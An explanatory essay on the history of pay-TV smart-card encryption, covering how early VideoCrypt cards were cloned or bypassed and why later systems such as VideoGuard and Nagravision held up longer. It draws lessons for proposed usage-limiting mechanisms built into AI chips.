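# How later pay-TV encryption systems resisted card cloning for years, and what carries over to limits built into AI chips

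## How pay-TV encryption works and why early cards were copied

Anyone with a dish or a cable socket can pick up a pay-TV signal, so the broadcaster has to make it useless to people who have not paid. A conditional access system is the hardware, software and messages that let only authorised receivers decrypt a broadcast. From the late 1980s, many of these systems kept their most important secrets in a smart card, a plastic card with a small computer chip that the subscriber slots into the receiver. During the 1990s, pirates repeatedly copied these cards and sold the copies by mail order. Several later systems, including DigiCipher 2 in North America and later versions of NDS VideoGuard and Nagravision, went years without a working market in copied cards.

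The difference is also relevant to AI chips. Policy researchers have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or its module that verify or limit how or where someone uses the chip. Pay-TV engineers spent decades on the similar problem of making a device enforce a rule against the person who has it at home. Their early failures explain most of what they built afterwards.

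### From the broadcaster to the screen

*Functional model of a conditional access system* (EBU Project Group B/CA, 1995), written for members of the European Broadcasting Union, describes how pay-TV encryption usually works. The station scrambles the picture and sound using a short key called the control word. In 1995 a control word was typically 60 bits long, and the station replaced it every two to ten seconds. A chip in the receiver descrambles the picture and sound if it has the current control word.

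The station must therefore send each control word to paying receivers over the same public signal. It encrypts the control word, adds the conditions for access (such as which subscription the programme belongs to) and broadcasts the result alongside the picture as an entitlement control message (ECM). Opening an ECM requires a longer-lived key, called the service key. Entitlement management messages (EMMs) deliver these longer-lived keys or change a subscriber's rights, including granting or removing them. The station addresses each EMM to a single card or a group of cards, which read it using secret keys stored inside them.

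The subscriber's receiver separates these messages from the picture and passes them to the card. The card uses any EMM addressed to it to update its record of the subscriber's rights. When an ECM arrives, the card compares the access conditions with that record. If they match, it recovers the control word and sends it back to the receiver for the descrambling chip to use. The card repeats this every few seconds, when the next control word is due.

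Pay-TV systems kept their secrets on a removable card mostly because it saved money. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM*, explains that descrambling video took a custom chip that was worth making in bulk and leaving in place for years, while key handling fitted on a cheap card that the operator could replace after a break. McCormac (1995), in *Pay TV FAQ*, a guide to the European piracy scene, called the older approach of sealing the secrets into the receiver fundamentally flawed, because one successful hack meant replacing or upgrading every decoder.

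### One-way signals and scarce bandwidth

A home satellite dish receives signals but does not transmit them. The EBU group considered adding a return path by telephone modem and thought the benefits well worth the cost. But it noted that receivers would be more expensive, that some homes had no telephone or none near the television, and that nobody could use the line for calls while the receiver was connected, so designers could not rely on a return path. Roelse, an engineer at the conditional access company Irdeto, assumes in *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* that no return channel exists. Without one, a broadcaster cannot count how many are watching, ask a receiver to identify itself, or confirm that a cancelled card received the order to stop.

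Bandwidth was the other difficulty, since operators wanted to use it for television. Anderson puts the capacity of the early systems at around ten messages a second. At that rate, sending one message to each of five million subscribers takes nearly six days. (Anderson says "over a week"; the 2008 edition of the chapter put the daily total at a bit over half a million messages, which accounts for the difference.) Sending each of those subscribers a separately encrypted control word every ten seconds would take 500,000 messages a second, fifty thousand times the available capacity.

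The station scrambles the picture once, with one control word for everybody, and sends that control word in an ECM that every authorised card can open. All those cards must therefore hold a common secret. Roelse describes this secret as a key shared between all authorised receivers that protects a series of control words.

Scarce bandwidth also affected how operators dealt with people who stopped paying. Operators could not keep re-authorising millions of paying customers one by one, so they mostly sent messages that switched off the cards of those who had stopped. Hobbyists responded with the blocker, a device that sat between the receiver and the card and removed any switch-off message. A subscriber could then cancel and keep using the card, and the operator could not detect this because it had no return path.

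### Cloning, altering and sharing

Cloning means making a card, device or program that reproduces the secrets and behaviour of a genuine card. The attacker has to obtain the algorithm and key that the card uses to turn a broadcast message into a control word. This can be very hard, but one extraction can serve every household within the satellite's range until the operator changes the secrets. Each further copy costs no more than its parts, or nothing if it is software. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist who studied these systems, wrote a program called Season7 that let a PC take the place of a Sky card. According to Kuhn (1999), in *TV-Crypt Terminology and Introductory Literature*, the original aim was to watch the seventh season of a *Star Trek* series. The first version went to around ten people in April 1994, and others then extended it and published it under various new names.

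Secrets can also leak from places other than the card. Anderson describes someone who bought a used PC, searched its disk for deleted files, and recovered a pay-TV operator's whole subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts used it to write software that fully emulated a card but left out the code that carried out switch-off commands.

An attacker can also take a genuine card and change what it permits. The card still computes the control words, so the attacker doesn't need to build a device that does. The attacker must instead forge messages that the card will accept as the station's own. In July 1994, members of Kuhn's TV-Crypt mailing list did this with a program called Phoenix, which sent forged activation messages to Sky's cards. McCormac reports that commercial pirates obtained the program and used it to open every channel on cards whose owners had paid only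 for the basic package, and to reactivate cards that Sky had disabled.

Phoenix worked on any card of that generation, but it spread less easily than a clone because each viewer still needed a real card. Each real card also had a number, which Sky could keep using to send it switch-off messages. The altered cards lasted a few days at first, but only a few hours once Sky repeated the messages more often, so the pirates had to combine Phoenix with blocking.

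In control-word redistribution, the attacker takes out an ordinary subscription, copies the control words as they leave the card, and sends them live to receivers that lack them. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the card, extract a secret or forge a message. In VideoCrypt, the system Sky used, the control words amounted to only 60 bits every two and a half seconds, or 24 bits a second. One card can supply as many receivers as the attacker's communication link can reach.

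In the 1990s that link was the weak point, and the form of redistribution that caught on was delayed. A subscriber logged the card's answers during a programme and put the log online. Other people, who had taped the scrambled broadcast, downloaded the log and played the tape through their decoders. *Some technical details about Videocrypt* (Kuhn 1996) puts the size of such a log at about 17 kilobytes for an hour of television. Anderson calls this a minor nuisance to the industry, because few viewers would buy or build the adapter it required. Operators had good reason to worry more about clones at the time, but changing the secret in the cards stops clones and doesn't stop redistribution, because the attacker's genuine card gets the new secret too.

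### VideoCrypt

News Datacom, later renamed NDS, developed VideoCrypt, and British Sky Broadcasting was its best-known user. The scrambler cut each line of the picture at one of 256 possible points and swapped the two pieces, but left the sound unscrambled. About every 2.5 seconds, the card ran a 32-byte message from the broadcast through a secret hash function (a calculation that reduces a message to a short result and is very hard to guess from examples) and returned a 60-bit answer. The receiver used that answer to work out where to cut and rejoin the lines.

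VideoCrypt thus differs a little from the EBU group's model. The card did not decrypt a control word; it calculated one, and the station made the same calculation at its end. Anderson writes the general form for systems of this kind as

CW = MAC(K; ECM₁, ECM₂, ECM₃, ECM₄)

where CW is the control word, MAC is a keyed hash and K is a master key held in the card. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the subscriber or on the individual card. Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, a set of lecture slides, lists this as a vulnerability: all VideoCrypt cards working on the same channel reply identically. Anything that held K and the hash function would give the right answer in any decoder.

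In early 1993 somebody obtained the hash function and keys used in Sky's VideoCrypt cards. Most stations using VideoCrypt had the same hash function and differed only in a 32-byte table of keys, so the damage went well beyond Sky. The pirates built clone cards from a simple circuit board and a cheap off-the-shelf microcontroller. The clones were easier to design than News Datacom's genuine cards because they needed only the hash function and the routines for communicating with the decoder, and could omit everything that handled activation, deactivation and pay-per-view. Pirates also found that they could reprogram one of the decoder's chips to do the calculation, so that the viewer needed no card.

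How the secret got out is still unclear. Kuhn thought that someone at the manufacturer released it or that someone read the memory of a card's chip, which he considered very difficult but possible. A former employee said in the Australian Financial Review's *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (2002) that the early cards left out part of the algorithm to save money, and that British pirates exploited the gap. This may well be part of the story, but it does not explain how the clone makers got a hash function that gave correct answers.

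VideoCrypt's designers had foreseen counterfeit cards and included a test to catch them, the Fiat–Shamir identification scheme. Each card has a number V and a secret S, chosen so that S² = V modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes. Finding S from V is impractical for anyone who does not know the primes. The test then runs as follows:

1. The card picks a random number R and sends the decoder X = R² mod N.
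2. The decoder passes on a challenge bit Q, either 0 or 1, which it has received from the broadcaster.
3. The card replies with Y = R if Q is 0, or with Y = R·S mod N if Q is 1.
4. The decoder checks that Y² equals X in the former case, or X·V in the latter, modulo N.

A counterfeit card without S can prepare a correct reply to one value of Q but not both, so it should fail about half the time and be exposed within a few rounds. The decoder was supposed to reject any card that failed, but according to Kuhn's slides, the first generation of decoders didn't reject them.

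Enforcing the test would have given only limited protection. The decoder kept no record of earlier exchanges and could not tell whether X was new each time, so a pirate card could pass by repeating one set of values recorded from any genuine card. The test was also separate from the calculation that produced the picture. A clone that failed the test still returned the right control word, so it would work unless the decoder refused the card. By then the decoders were in people's homes, and the operator could not fix them by sending out new cards.

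Sky could change the hash function by issuing new cards. It did so on 18 May 1994 and again on 31 October 1995, and both times every clone stopped working. McCormac describes a temporary hack in June 1994 that survived a few weeks, and then working PC programs again just before Christmas. Between card swaps, Sky and News Datacom broadcast messages that exploited small differences between the clones' software and that of genuine cards, and the pirates corrected their software. By the middle of 1995, according to Anderson, Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Operators did not want to swap cards more than once a year, because a new card cost several dollars per subscriber and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month.

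Kuhn concluded that the card chips of the day were unsuitable for holding secrets shared by a whole system. He also identified two faults that a new card would not fix. One was that the scrambling could be undone without a key. Neighbouring lines of a picture look much alike, so a fast enough computer could find the cut points by matching the lines up, although in the mid-1990s this gave a poor picture and cost far more than a subscription.

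The other fault was that the decoder added nothing of its own to the exchange with the card. Every VideoCrypt decoder tuned to a channel exchanged the same messages with its card at the same moment, so a card's answer recorded in one house also worked in others. Kuhn (2000), in *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7*, still recommended recorded card answers to people who wanted to watch Sky without a card, two card generations after the last public hack. These recordings remained usable in principle until Sky ended its VideoCrypt broadcasts on 1 October 2001.

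## How long the later systems held, and how we know

The VideoCrypt cards that Sky issued in May 1994 kept pirates out for about seven months, apart from a few weeks in June. Fourteen years later the company that designed them, by then called NDS, told investors that nobody had compromised its cards in recent years.

The claim that a system held can mean several things. The strongest is that nobody extracted the secrets from a card. A weaker one is that nobody sold working clones. The weakest is that piracy continued but operators could tolerate the losses.

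Clones on general sale are fairly easy to detect, since the sellers have to reach customers. Secretly extracting the secrets from a card is much harder to detect, and rival companies had reasons to do it. In 2002 the French broadcaster Canal Plus sued NDS, alleging that NDS engineers had cracked its cards and that an employee had leaked the code to a pirate website. NDS called the allegations baseless. EchoStar, which ran the American satellite service DISH Network, later sued NDS over DISH's cards. NDS maintained that it had only reverse-engineered them and had no part in hacking, according to Dark Reading's *Dish Says Hacker Hired to Break Into Its Network*. Whatever the truth of those cases, a well-equipped laboratory could clearly study a competitor's card without selling a clone.

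### VideoGuard

DirecTV, the largest satellite operator in the United States, launched in 1994 with cards from NDS. By April 2002 it was mailing more than 15 million fourth-generation cards to over 10 million customers. In Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, a DirecTV executive said the swap would cost "several tens of millions of dollars". Each card cost less than $10, but DirecTV also had to pay for postage, printing and telephone support. When the Department of Justice announced charges against satellite pirates after FBI searches in October 2002, it said DirecTV's latest card had cost more than $25 million to develop.

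Abe Peled, the chief executive of NDS, thought this kind of expense was unavoidable. "All smart cards can be hacked if left in the field long enough," he said in 2002, as quoted in Out-Law News' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*. NDS therefore planned to replace cards periodically. Peled was responding to the Canal Plus lawsuit and blaming Canal Plus for not having a similar plan, and his company sold replacement cards. But DirecTV's experience up to then supported him.

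DirecTV's next card did much better. Jimmy Schaeffler, a consultant to pay-TV operators, wrote in Next TV's *The State of TV Piracy In North America, Circa Q4, 2010* that DirecTV had been using a custom card since the first half of 2004 and that nobody had hacked it in almost 66 months. He had expected such a card to last 24 months at most. (Sixty-six months from early 2004 ends in the second half of 2009, so he may have written this well before the date in the title.) Schaeffler had long advised operators to buy specialised cards, so the result supported his own advice. He didn't say who designed the card. DirecTV had planned to take the work in-house in 2002, but by 2006 it was NDS's largest customer again.

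NDS's own filings give better evidence, mainly because the news was bad for its sales. *Form 10-K* (2006), its annual report to American investors, still said that NDS provided customers with periodic replacement cards. VideoGuard was then used in 65.0 million receivers. Two years later it was used in 90.3 million, and *Form 10-K* (2008) reported that the security of NDS's cards had "not been compromised in recent years". Some customers had therefore delayed or restricted their card swaps, and NDS expected lower revenue from conditional access as a result.

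In the quarter to September 2008, NDS's revenue from conditional access fell 19%, from $121 million a year earlier to $98 million, although it shipped more cards, informitv reported. Peled, who had said in 2002 that cards needed regular replacement, now had to explain to investors the effect of customers replacing them less often. In Satellite Today's *NDS Sees Revenue, Profits Fall* (2008), he attributed the results to volume discounts, new prices that reflected "different smart card change-over policies", and operators that reissued returned cards to new subscribers.

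Some operators decided they could keep their old cards, even though they risked losing subscribers if clones appeared. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary claim about security, but it is limited because NDS never said when its "recent years" began, and discounts explain part of the fall in revenue. Some contracts also required NDS to supply future cards that customers had already paid for, so fewer swaps were not entirely a loss for the company.

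The filing is good evidence that nobody was selling VideoGuard clones on any scale. It is weaker evidence that nobody had extracted the secrets, because NDS could only know about extractions that came to light. Pirates could also have been redistributing control words widely without contradicting the filing.

The evidence for Sky's digital service is indirect. BSkyB used VideoGuard and provided 20.9% of NDS's revenue in the year to June 2008, but NDS did not name the customers that had postponed replacing their cards. Still, if a working clone of Sky's current cards had existed, NDS's statement to investors would have been false.

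Peled's remark still holds, since he set no time limit and operators kept replacing cards, though less often. But they could now wait much longer than he had suggested. In its *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2011), prepared for a share offering, NDS counted about 110 million households using its conditional access and advertised a "proven security track record". Companies selling shares tend to describe themselves this way, so the delayed card swaps of 2008 are better evidence for the claim.

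### Nagravision

Nagravision, a system from the Swiss company Kudelski, has a more mixed record. Hong Kong's cable operator installed a new digital system in September 2001, partly to stop piracy, and pirate devices for it reached specialist shops 18 months later. Laura Fullton, a Nagravision product manager, told the city's legislature about this in *Overview of Worldwide Pay TV Piracy Countermeasures* (2003). She was asking for stronger laws and argued that technology alone was not enough, so she had a reason to exaggerate the piracy, but little reason to invent a failure of her own company's product.

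In the United States, EchoStar finished replacing most of its older Nagravision cards at the end of 2005. A few months later it told investors that thieves had compromised its encryption and might do so again. Kudelski replied that this affected only cards installed in 2003 or before. Its finance chief added that these older versions still made up more than half of EchoStar's cards, as Forrester reported for *TVBEurope*. The two companies disagreed about how many of the older cards had been replaced.

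The disagreement matters because a new card does little good until the operator stops serving the old one. While subscribers still use old cards, the operator has to broadcast entitlement control messages that those cards can open, and clones of the old cards can open them too. To address this, DirecTV planned in 2002 to turn off the old signal once its customers had switched.

When EchoStar sued the receiver distributor ViewTech, it estimated that 2 million homes were watching DISH with pirate software, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Sues Box Dealer*. The viewers used "free-to-air" receivers, legal boxes for watching unencrypted satellite channels, and downloaded software that made the boxes imitate genuine DISH cards. In February 2008, Germany's Premiere said that hackers had bypassed its Nagravision security and that this had hurt sales in the previous quarter. Kudelski promised to replace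 the cards, according to Expatica's *Kudelski shares drop sharply amid concerns over cracked encryption system* (2008).

Kudelski began supplying its third generation of security in the second half of 2007. During 2008 it delivered more than 25 million upgrade cards to operators including DISH, Bell in Canada and Sogecable in Spain, and the operators completed the migration in early 2009, according to Advanced Television's *Kudelski Group reports Q2* (2009). DISH told shareholders in its *Annual Report* (2010) that it had finished replacing its cards in the second quarter of 2009 and that this had "re-secured" the system. It had 14.1 million subscribers at the end of 2009.

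DISH was cautious about how long this would last and expected to replace the cards again. Listed companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, but DISH's earlier security measures had also sometimes worked only for short periods or not at all.

Kudelski had a stronger interest in long-lived cards than NDS did. In 2003 it began moving large operators from buying cards to paying a regular fee for each card in use, with replacements included. Kudelski Group's *Annual Report 2008* says that the company wanted to profit from the longer life of its new cards and that it prosecuted pirates partly to extend that life. The fee model gave Kudelski good reason both to build durable cards and to describe them as durable, so its own praise for the third generation is weak evidence.

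A pirate's spending is more informative. Jung Kwak, the founder of ViewTech, sold free-to-air receivers that were popular for watching DISH. In October 2009 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the new cards, known in the trade as Nagra 3. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California (2010), he and two others had decided in about March 2008 to hire hackers so that people would keep buying his receivers. He paid $20,000 in cash for photographs of a dissected card, supposedly a Nagra 3, and offered $250,000 for the contents of its memory. Prosecutors did not report that anyone collected the reward.

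In the 1990s, Kuhn wrote in *Attacks on Pay-TV* that pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they saw a chance of gain. Kwak saw such a chance and had the money, but his admissions suggest that he could not easily buy the secrets of the Nagra 3 card. They do not show that nobody had read one.

### From clones to shared control words

DISH's lawsuits describe what pirates did next. Its *Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2016) against a viewer in Indianapolis explains that pirates using software that imitated a card had to update it each time DISH changed its keys or sent out another countermeasure. They turned to control-word redistribution, which DISH also called internet key sharing. A server held several genuine cards with paid subscriptions. When a viewer changed channel, the pirate receiver requested the control word from the server over the internet. Some pirate services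 sold one-year subscriptions.

VideoCrypt hobbyists had shared recordings, but household internet connections later let pirates share control words live. DISH acknowledged that this still worked after it moved to Nagra 3, because the pirates' servers used genuine cards.

Pirates were already sharing control words before the last old cards were gone. DISH Network's *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* (2009) alleges that a man in Minnesota opened a residential account in March 2009 and activated four receivers and cards. DISH said its investigators had confirmed that at least three of them were supplying control words to other people. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but DISH had no obvious reason to tell a court that its expensive new cards failed to stop this kind of piracy unless it was true.

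Schaeffler estimated that about 200,000 people were watching DISH, Bell and other services through shared cards. He called these arrangements "clones", although they were redistribution. By his account, one card could serve about 100 people at a time before channel changes became too slow. At that rate, 2,000 genuine cards could have served all 200,000 people.

He put the loss at $120 million a year by assuming that all these viewers would otherwise have paid $50 a month, though many would surely have paid nothing. Even if all 200,000 had been watching DISH, they would have equalled about 1.4% of its subscribers, whereas Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards in mid-1995. The 200,000 figure is also a tenth of EchoStar's earlier estimate of 2 million homes. The two estimates come from different people, neither neutral, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. Still, together they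 suggest that losses became more tolerable after the card swap, even though piracy continued.

Other court figures are less reliable measures of the losses. In the case against NDS, DISH's lawyers claimed $900 million in lost revenue from pirated cards, but a larger number helped their client. A judge ordered Kwak to pay DISH $214.9 million, but Kwak represented himself and did not oppose the claim, according to Satellite Today's *EchoStar Dish Network Win Two Key Court Decisions in Ongoing Lawsuits* (2011).

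Schaeffler also predicted that Nagra 3 would deteriorate within a year until millions of people were watching DISH and Bell for little or nothing. DISH described no such collapse in its 2016 complaint and still called Nagra 3 the latest generation of NagraStar's technology. Lawyers reuse this sort of background passage from case to case, so "latest" may have been out of date. By 2014, the vendor had turned its attention to redistribution. SatNews (2014) reported that Nagra, as the Kudelski business now called itself, was working with EchoStar on a single device that would both recover the control word and descramble the picture.

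### Why the clones disappeared

New cards are the obvious explanation for the disappearance of the market for clones, but operators were also sending countermeasures, police were arresting pirates, and the pirates were finding other methods. Any of these might have ended that market.

Countermeasures alone can't explain why the later systems held. NDS and DISH both altered their genuine cards over the air so that counterfeits would stop working. DISH did this throughout the years when free-to-air receivers were popular, but pirates kept posting new code online. The countermeasures made clones more trouble to own, which by DISH's account helped push pirates towards sharing. Countermeasures worked far better against pirates who could no longer read the current card.

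The effect of prosecutions is harder to separate from that of the cards, because the FBI's searches of October 2002 came shortly before DirecTV's durable card. But the same federal laws protected DISH, and the charges that followed covered attacks on both companies' systems. If Schaeffler is right about DirecTV, it had no clones from 2004, while DISH had a serious problem until about 2009. DirecTV was also the bigger target, with over 18.5 million subscribers at the end of 2009, so a general fear of prison does not explain the difference. The comparison still does not prove that the card was the only cause, because DirecTV may have pursued pirates harder, and some pirates may have left it alone because DISH was easier to attack.

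Kwak's business gives a second comparison, over a few years at one company. EchoStar sued him before it introduced the new cards, and he kept selling receivers. According to the indictment, as quoted in ecoustics' *Feds indicts 3 for conspiring to violate DMCA*, his sales were "dramatically reduced" after DISH introduced its new encryption. The drop came before the criminal case against him. This account helped prosecutors, who had to show why he wanted the card broken, but it fits well with his offer of $250,000.

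Pirates seem more likely to have turned to redistributing control words because cloning had become difficult than because they had already lost interest in it. A clone has advantages for a pirate because it needs no internet connection or server, and there is no subscribed card for the operator to find and switch off. Kwak evidently still thought a clone worth a quarter of a million dollars in 2008. Redistribution probably did reduce the demand for clones after 2009, since someone who can buy control words for a modest fee has less reason to pay for research on a difficult chip.

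Pirates can also take the decoded picture from one paying subscriber's receiver and stream it over the internet. Their viewers need no satellite dish, and the conditional access system has no control over what they receive. Streaming is a poor explanation for DirecTV's record between 2004 and 2009, because at the end of that period DISH was still describing internet video as competition that it expected to grow. It is a much better explanation for the following decade. If pirates didn't clone a card because streaming was easier, the lack of clones is weak evidence that the card was secure, so the years before streaming became easy are the more useful test of VideoGuard and Nagravision.

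## Card chips built to be hard to copy

The early Sky cards were easy to clone because their secrets were only data that would work on any cheap microcontroller. Designers of later cards moved part of the calculation into custom circuits, which a pirate would have to trace and rebuild. They also gave different cards different keys, so opening one card revealed less about the others.

### From stored secrets to custom circuits

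Card makers first tried keeping some secrets in reserve. Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) describes cards that held several keys or algorithms but used only some of them at a time. Pirates could record the signals between a card's processor and its memory, but these revealed only the secrets in use. When pirate cards appeared, the operator broadcast a command that switched genuine cards to secrets the pirates had not seen. This defence failed once Oliver Kömmerling, a chip-security specialist, found a way to read a card's whole memory, including the secrets held in reserve.

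What a custom circuit does depends on how its thousands of logic gates are connected, and a pirate can't learn this by reading the card's memory. (A gate performs one small step of logic, such as outputting a 1 only when both its inputs are 1.) The pirate has to photograph the chip layer by layer and work out the connections. A pirate card that imitates the circuit in software also needs a faster, more expensive processor.

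Pirates defeated the first version without copying the circuit. Its designers had put the circuit on a separate chip inside the card. According to Anderson, this chip always computed the control word and passed it to the card's main processor, which was supposed to release it only if the customer had paid. Pirates tapped the wire between the two chips. Anderson does not name the card, but the description fits the P10 card that Sky introduced in October 1995. Kuhn shows a pirate device that kept the P10's custom circuit and replaced the card's processor with an external one. Each device used up a genuine card, which limited how many the pirates could make.

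Designers then built the circuit into the same chip as the processor, which left no wire to tap. Someone could still trace a few thousand gates by hand from photographs, but larger circuits with finer details required electron microscopes and special software. By the late 1990s some pirates were hiring commercial laboratories, which did much of their business analysing chips for patent disputes. Many of these laboratories were in Canada, where copying pay-TV cards was not a crime until 2002.

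NDS told investors in 2008 that its own engineers designed its card chips and outside companies manufactured them. The chips had functions that made copying harder, and the cards used encryption algorithms that NDS had developed. Each operator's cards were unique or had unique features, so an attack on one operator's card would not necessarily work on another's.

Few manufacturers could make NDS's custom chips, and NDS often depended on a single manufacturer for a generation of a customer's cards. NDS also risked being left with cards that no other customer could use. The filing shows that NDS invested heavily in the chips, but it does not describe them in enough detail to tell which features kept pirates out.

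### Stopping pirates from altering genuine cards

DirecTV based its first cards on the card that Sky had introduced in 1994, and pirates soon cloned them. Its next card, the H card, had a separate circuit for decryption, and a receiver could not show the picture without it. Pirates avoided having to copy the circuit by reprogramming genuine H cards to open channels that the customer had not paid for.

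*Dedicated nonvolatile memory* (Cocchi, Curren and Kahn, 2003), a patent application from DirecTV's parent company, explains why cards were vulnerable to this sort of attack. The card's processor controlled the memory that held the subscriber's rights, so someone who could trick the processor through the card's ordinary contacts could change that memory with cheap equipment.

The inventors proposed a second memory that only a fixed block of custom logic, not the processor, could read or write. That block could perform only a handful of operations. Messages sent to the card could not add new ones, so an attacker would have to modify the chip physically. The inventors expected this to be too expensive for most pirates, and they thought that physically opening one card would not usually lead to a cheap attack on the rest.

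A related patent by Cocchi, Curren and Kahn describes using this kind of memory to store a hidden number, different in every card, and tying the subscriber's rights to it. *Multiprocessor conditional access module and method for using the same* (Cocchi, Curren and Collier, 2009) describes dividing the decryption between two processors with separate memories. One processor partly decrypts the message containing the control word and the other finishes decrypting it, with the division of work changing over time. Someone who broke into one processor would have only part of the calculation.

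The inventors filed the first of these patents in February 2002, shortly before DirecTV began sending out its fourth-generation card. A DirecTV spokesman told Next TV that its own engineers had largely designed the card. The card may well have used some of the patented ideas, but the patents are evidence only that DirecTV had them.

CryptoFirewall, from the San Francisco company Cryptography Research, was a more thorough version of the same approach. The patent *Digital content protection method and apparatus* treats the card's main processor as untrustworthy from the start. CryptoFirewall is a circuit that sits between this processor and a protected memory containing the card's keys. The processor can give the circuit a value and get back a result, but it has no command for reading a key. In outline, the card opens a channel like this:

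1. The processor takes an encrypted rights key, a longer-lived key for a channel or package, from a broadcast message and passes it to the circuit.
2. The circuit decrypts the rights key using a key unique to that card, and stores the result in the protected memory.
3. When an ECM arrives, the processor passes the encrypted control word to the circuit.
4. The circuit uses the stored rights key to work out the control word, and returns it.

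In this design, the subscriber's rights are a key, and the calculation gives the wrong answer without the correct key. In a simpler card, the processor checks a record of the subscriber's rights, so a pirate who controls the processor can skip the check.

Sending every card its own encrypted rights key would use a lot of bandwidth, so another version of the design puts cards in batches of up to 64 that share a key. Each message includes a 64-bit mask, with one bit for each card in the batch. The circuit stops if its card's bit is not set. It also uses the mask in decrypting the rights key, so a pirate who sets an extra bit passes the check but gets a useless key.

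Cryptography Research also wanted the circuit to be hard to rebuild. A program connects its gates at random, and a real circuit could contain many thousands of them. The program produces the reverse of the circuit's calculation too, which the operator keeps and uses to prepare its messages. A pirate who has only the card cannot easily forge those messages without tracing the whole circuit.

The company aimed to make piracy unprofitable, partly by forcing pirates to repeat an expensive physical attack for each device they made. But the card still gave the control word to the receiver, so CryptoFirewall in a card could not stop pirates from redistributing it.

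By 2009 Cryptography Research and its partner SypherMedia planned to put CryptoFirewall in the receiver's main chip, to work with the card. Scientific American's *June 12 digital TV deadline approaches* quoted SypherMedia's chief executive as saying that a viewer with a tampered card "wouldn't get any TV". Protecting the card alone was no longer enough. Rambus, which sells security circuits of this kind, has since said that attackers can extract control words from receiver chips, along with the pairing keys that protect control words on their way from the card.

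### Different keys in different cards

Cards of one generation normally contain the same circuit, so a pirate who reconstructs it once can use the result against all of them. But each card can have its own key. An operator that buys a clone and finds out which card it was copied from can then stop sending new keys to that card. However, sending separate messages to millions of genuine cards can take days.

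Kuhn proposed a compromise in which the operator creates 300 keys and divides them into 10 groups of 30. Each card holds 10 keys, one from each group. The operator uses these keys to send out a session key, which all the cards need to decrypt programmes and which the operator can change. The operator can reach every card with 30 messages, one for each key in a single group.

Suppose pirates open 20 cards and the operator learns which keys they obtained. The operator stops using those keys and sends a new session key encrypted under the remaining keys. A genuine card misses the new session key only if the pirates have all 10 of its keys.

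If the operator assigns keys at random, the chance that a given opened card lacks a particular key is 29/30. The chance that all 20 opened cards lack it is (29/30)²⁰, or about 51%, so the pirates have any particular key with a probability of about 49%. The share of genuine cards left with only exposed keys is therefore

(1 − (29/30)²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0008, or about 0.08%

The pirates would know almost half of the 300 keys, but an operator with 10 million subscribers would have to replace only about 8,400 cards. It could reach all the other cards with roughly 150 messages. Even at the early systems' rate of ten messages a second, sending them would take about 15 seconds.

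If pirates open more cards, the operator would have to replace many more genuine ones, about 13% with 50 opened cards and about 71% with 100. Kuhn's scheme therefore works best with a chip that remains expensive to open even after pirates have learned how.

Kuhn's scheme protects the delivery of new session keys, which makes recovery from a breach much cheaper. But all authorised cards still share the session key, so the scheme does not prevent redistribution. Pirates who can read the key from a card that remains in service can give it to others until the operator changes it again. The operator also has to know which keys the pirates hold, and a careful pirate might keep some in reserve. Kuhn thought operators would have to continually monitor the pirate market and analyse pirate devices.

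### Secret designs and open ones

Kuhn favoured Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. He thought that obscure programming and customised processors worked for only a few days, and that more flexible key management should replace them.

Sky's 1994 card is a good example of Kuhn's point. Some broadcast messages made the card jump to obscure parts of its program, or read and change its memory. The designers intended this to defeat software that imitated the card on another kind of processor, but the pirates adapted. Even so, it had taken them about seven months to make a lasting copy of this card. Kuhn's "few days" is a fair estimate of how long such tricks help once pirates have the card's program, but getting the program can take much longer.

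Nagra defended secret designs in *Cardless Without Compromise Part 1* (2016), a white paper about receivers without cards. It warned operators against depending on a public standard from ETSI, the European standards body, to protect keys inside the receiver's chip. Anyone can read the standard, and Nagra argued that breaking it would give pirates the biggest possible payoff because it would affect every operator using it. The paper also quoted Farncombe, which had reviewed one of Nagra's products and thought the product's proprietary design made a useful attack less likely. Nagra had a commercial interest in this argument because it was selling the alternative to the standard.

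How much an attacker gains from breaking a design depends mainly on how many operators share it, whether or not the design is public. VideoCrypt's shared hash function was secret, yet one leak exposed most of the stations that used the system. Nagra said that all major chipmakers built Nagra's security block into their chips, which would make that block an attractive target too. NDS varied its cards between operators, which addresses this problem better than secrecy does. Secrecy helps more modestly, by making attackers spend time and money finding out what they could have read in a public standard.

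Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Cryptography Research could partly solve this by publishing the program that generated CryptoFirewall circuits and keeping only the wiring of each circuit secret. Experts could then check whether the program was likely to produce weak circuits. But the operator has to replace the chip to change the wiring, which is not true of a key.

A theft in 2002 provided a rough test of how much DirecTV's fourth-generation card depended on secrecy. DirecTV had given its lawyers confidential documents about the card for a lawsuit against NDS. Igor Serebryany, a student working for a copying service the lawyers had hired, stole some of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *L.A. Man Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Pertaining to 'Smart Card' Technology* (2003), DirecTV had previously kept some of the material only in encrypted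 form on drives at its own premises.

Serebryany allegedly sent documents to websites used by hackers, who were apparently unable to break the card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Man Pleads Guilty in Theft of DirecTV Secrets*. Hackers had compromised all three earlier generations. This suggests that the new card could resist attack even after at least some of its secrets leaked. The evidence is limited, though, because the newspaper was writing within months of the theft and did not say whether the documents included the full circuit or any keys.

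Anderson gives broader evidence that secrecy was not the main obstacle. He says almost none of the actual attacks on smart cards used inside information, and that most began with someone probing or measuring a card bought in a shop. Jung Kwak offered far more for the contents of the Nagra 3 card's memory than he paid for photographs of the chip, so he evidently did not think seeing the chip was enough.

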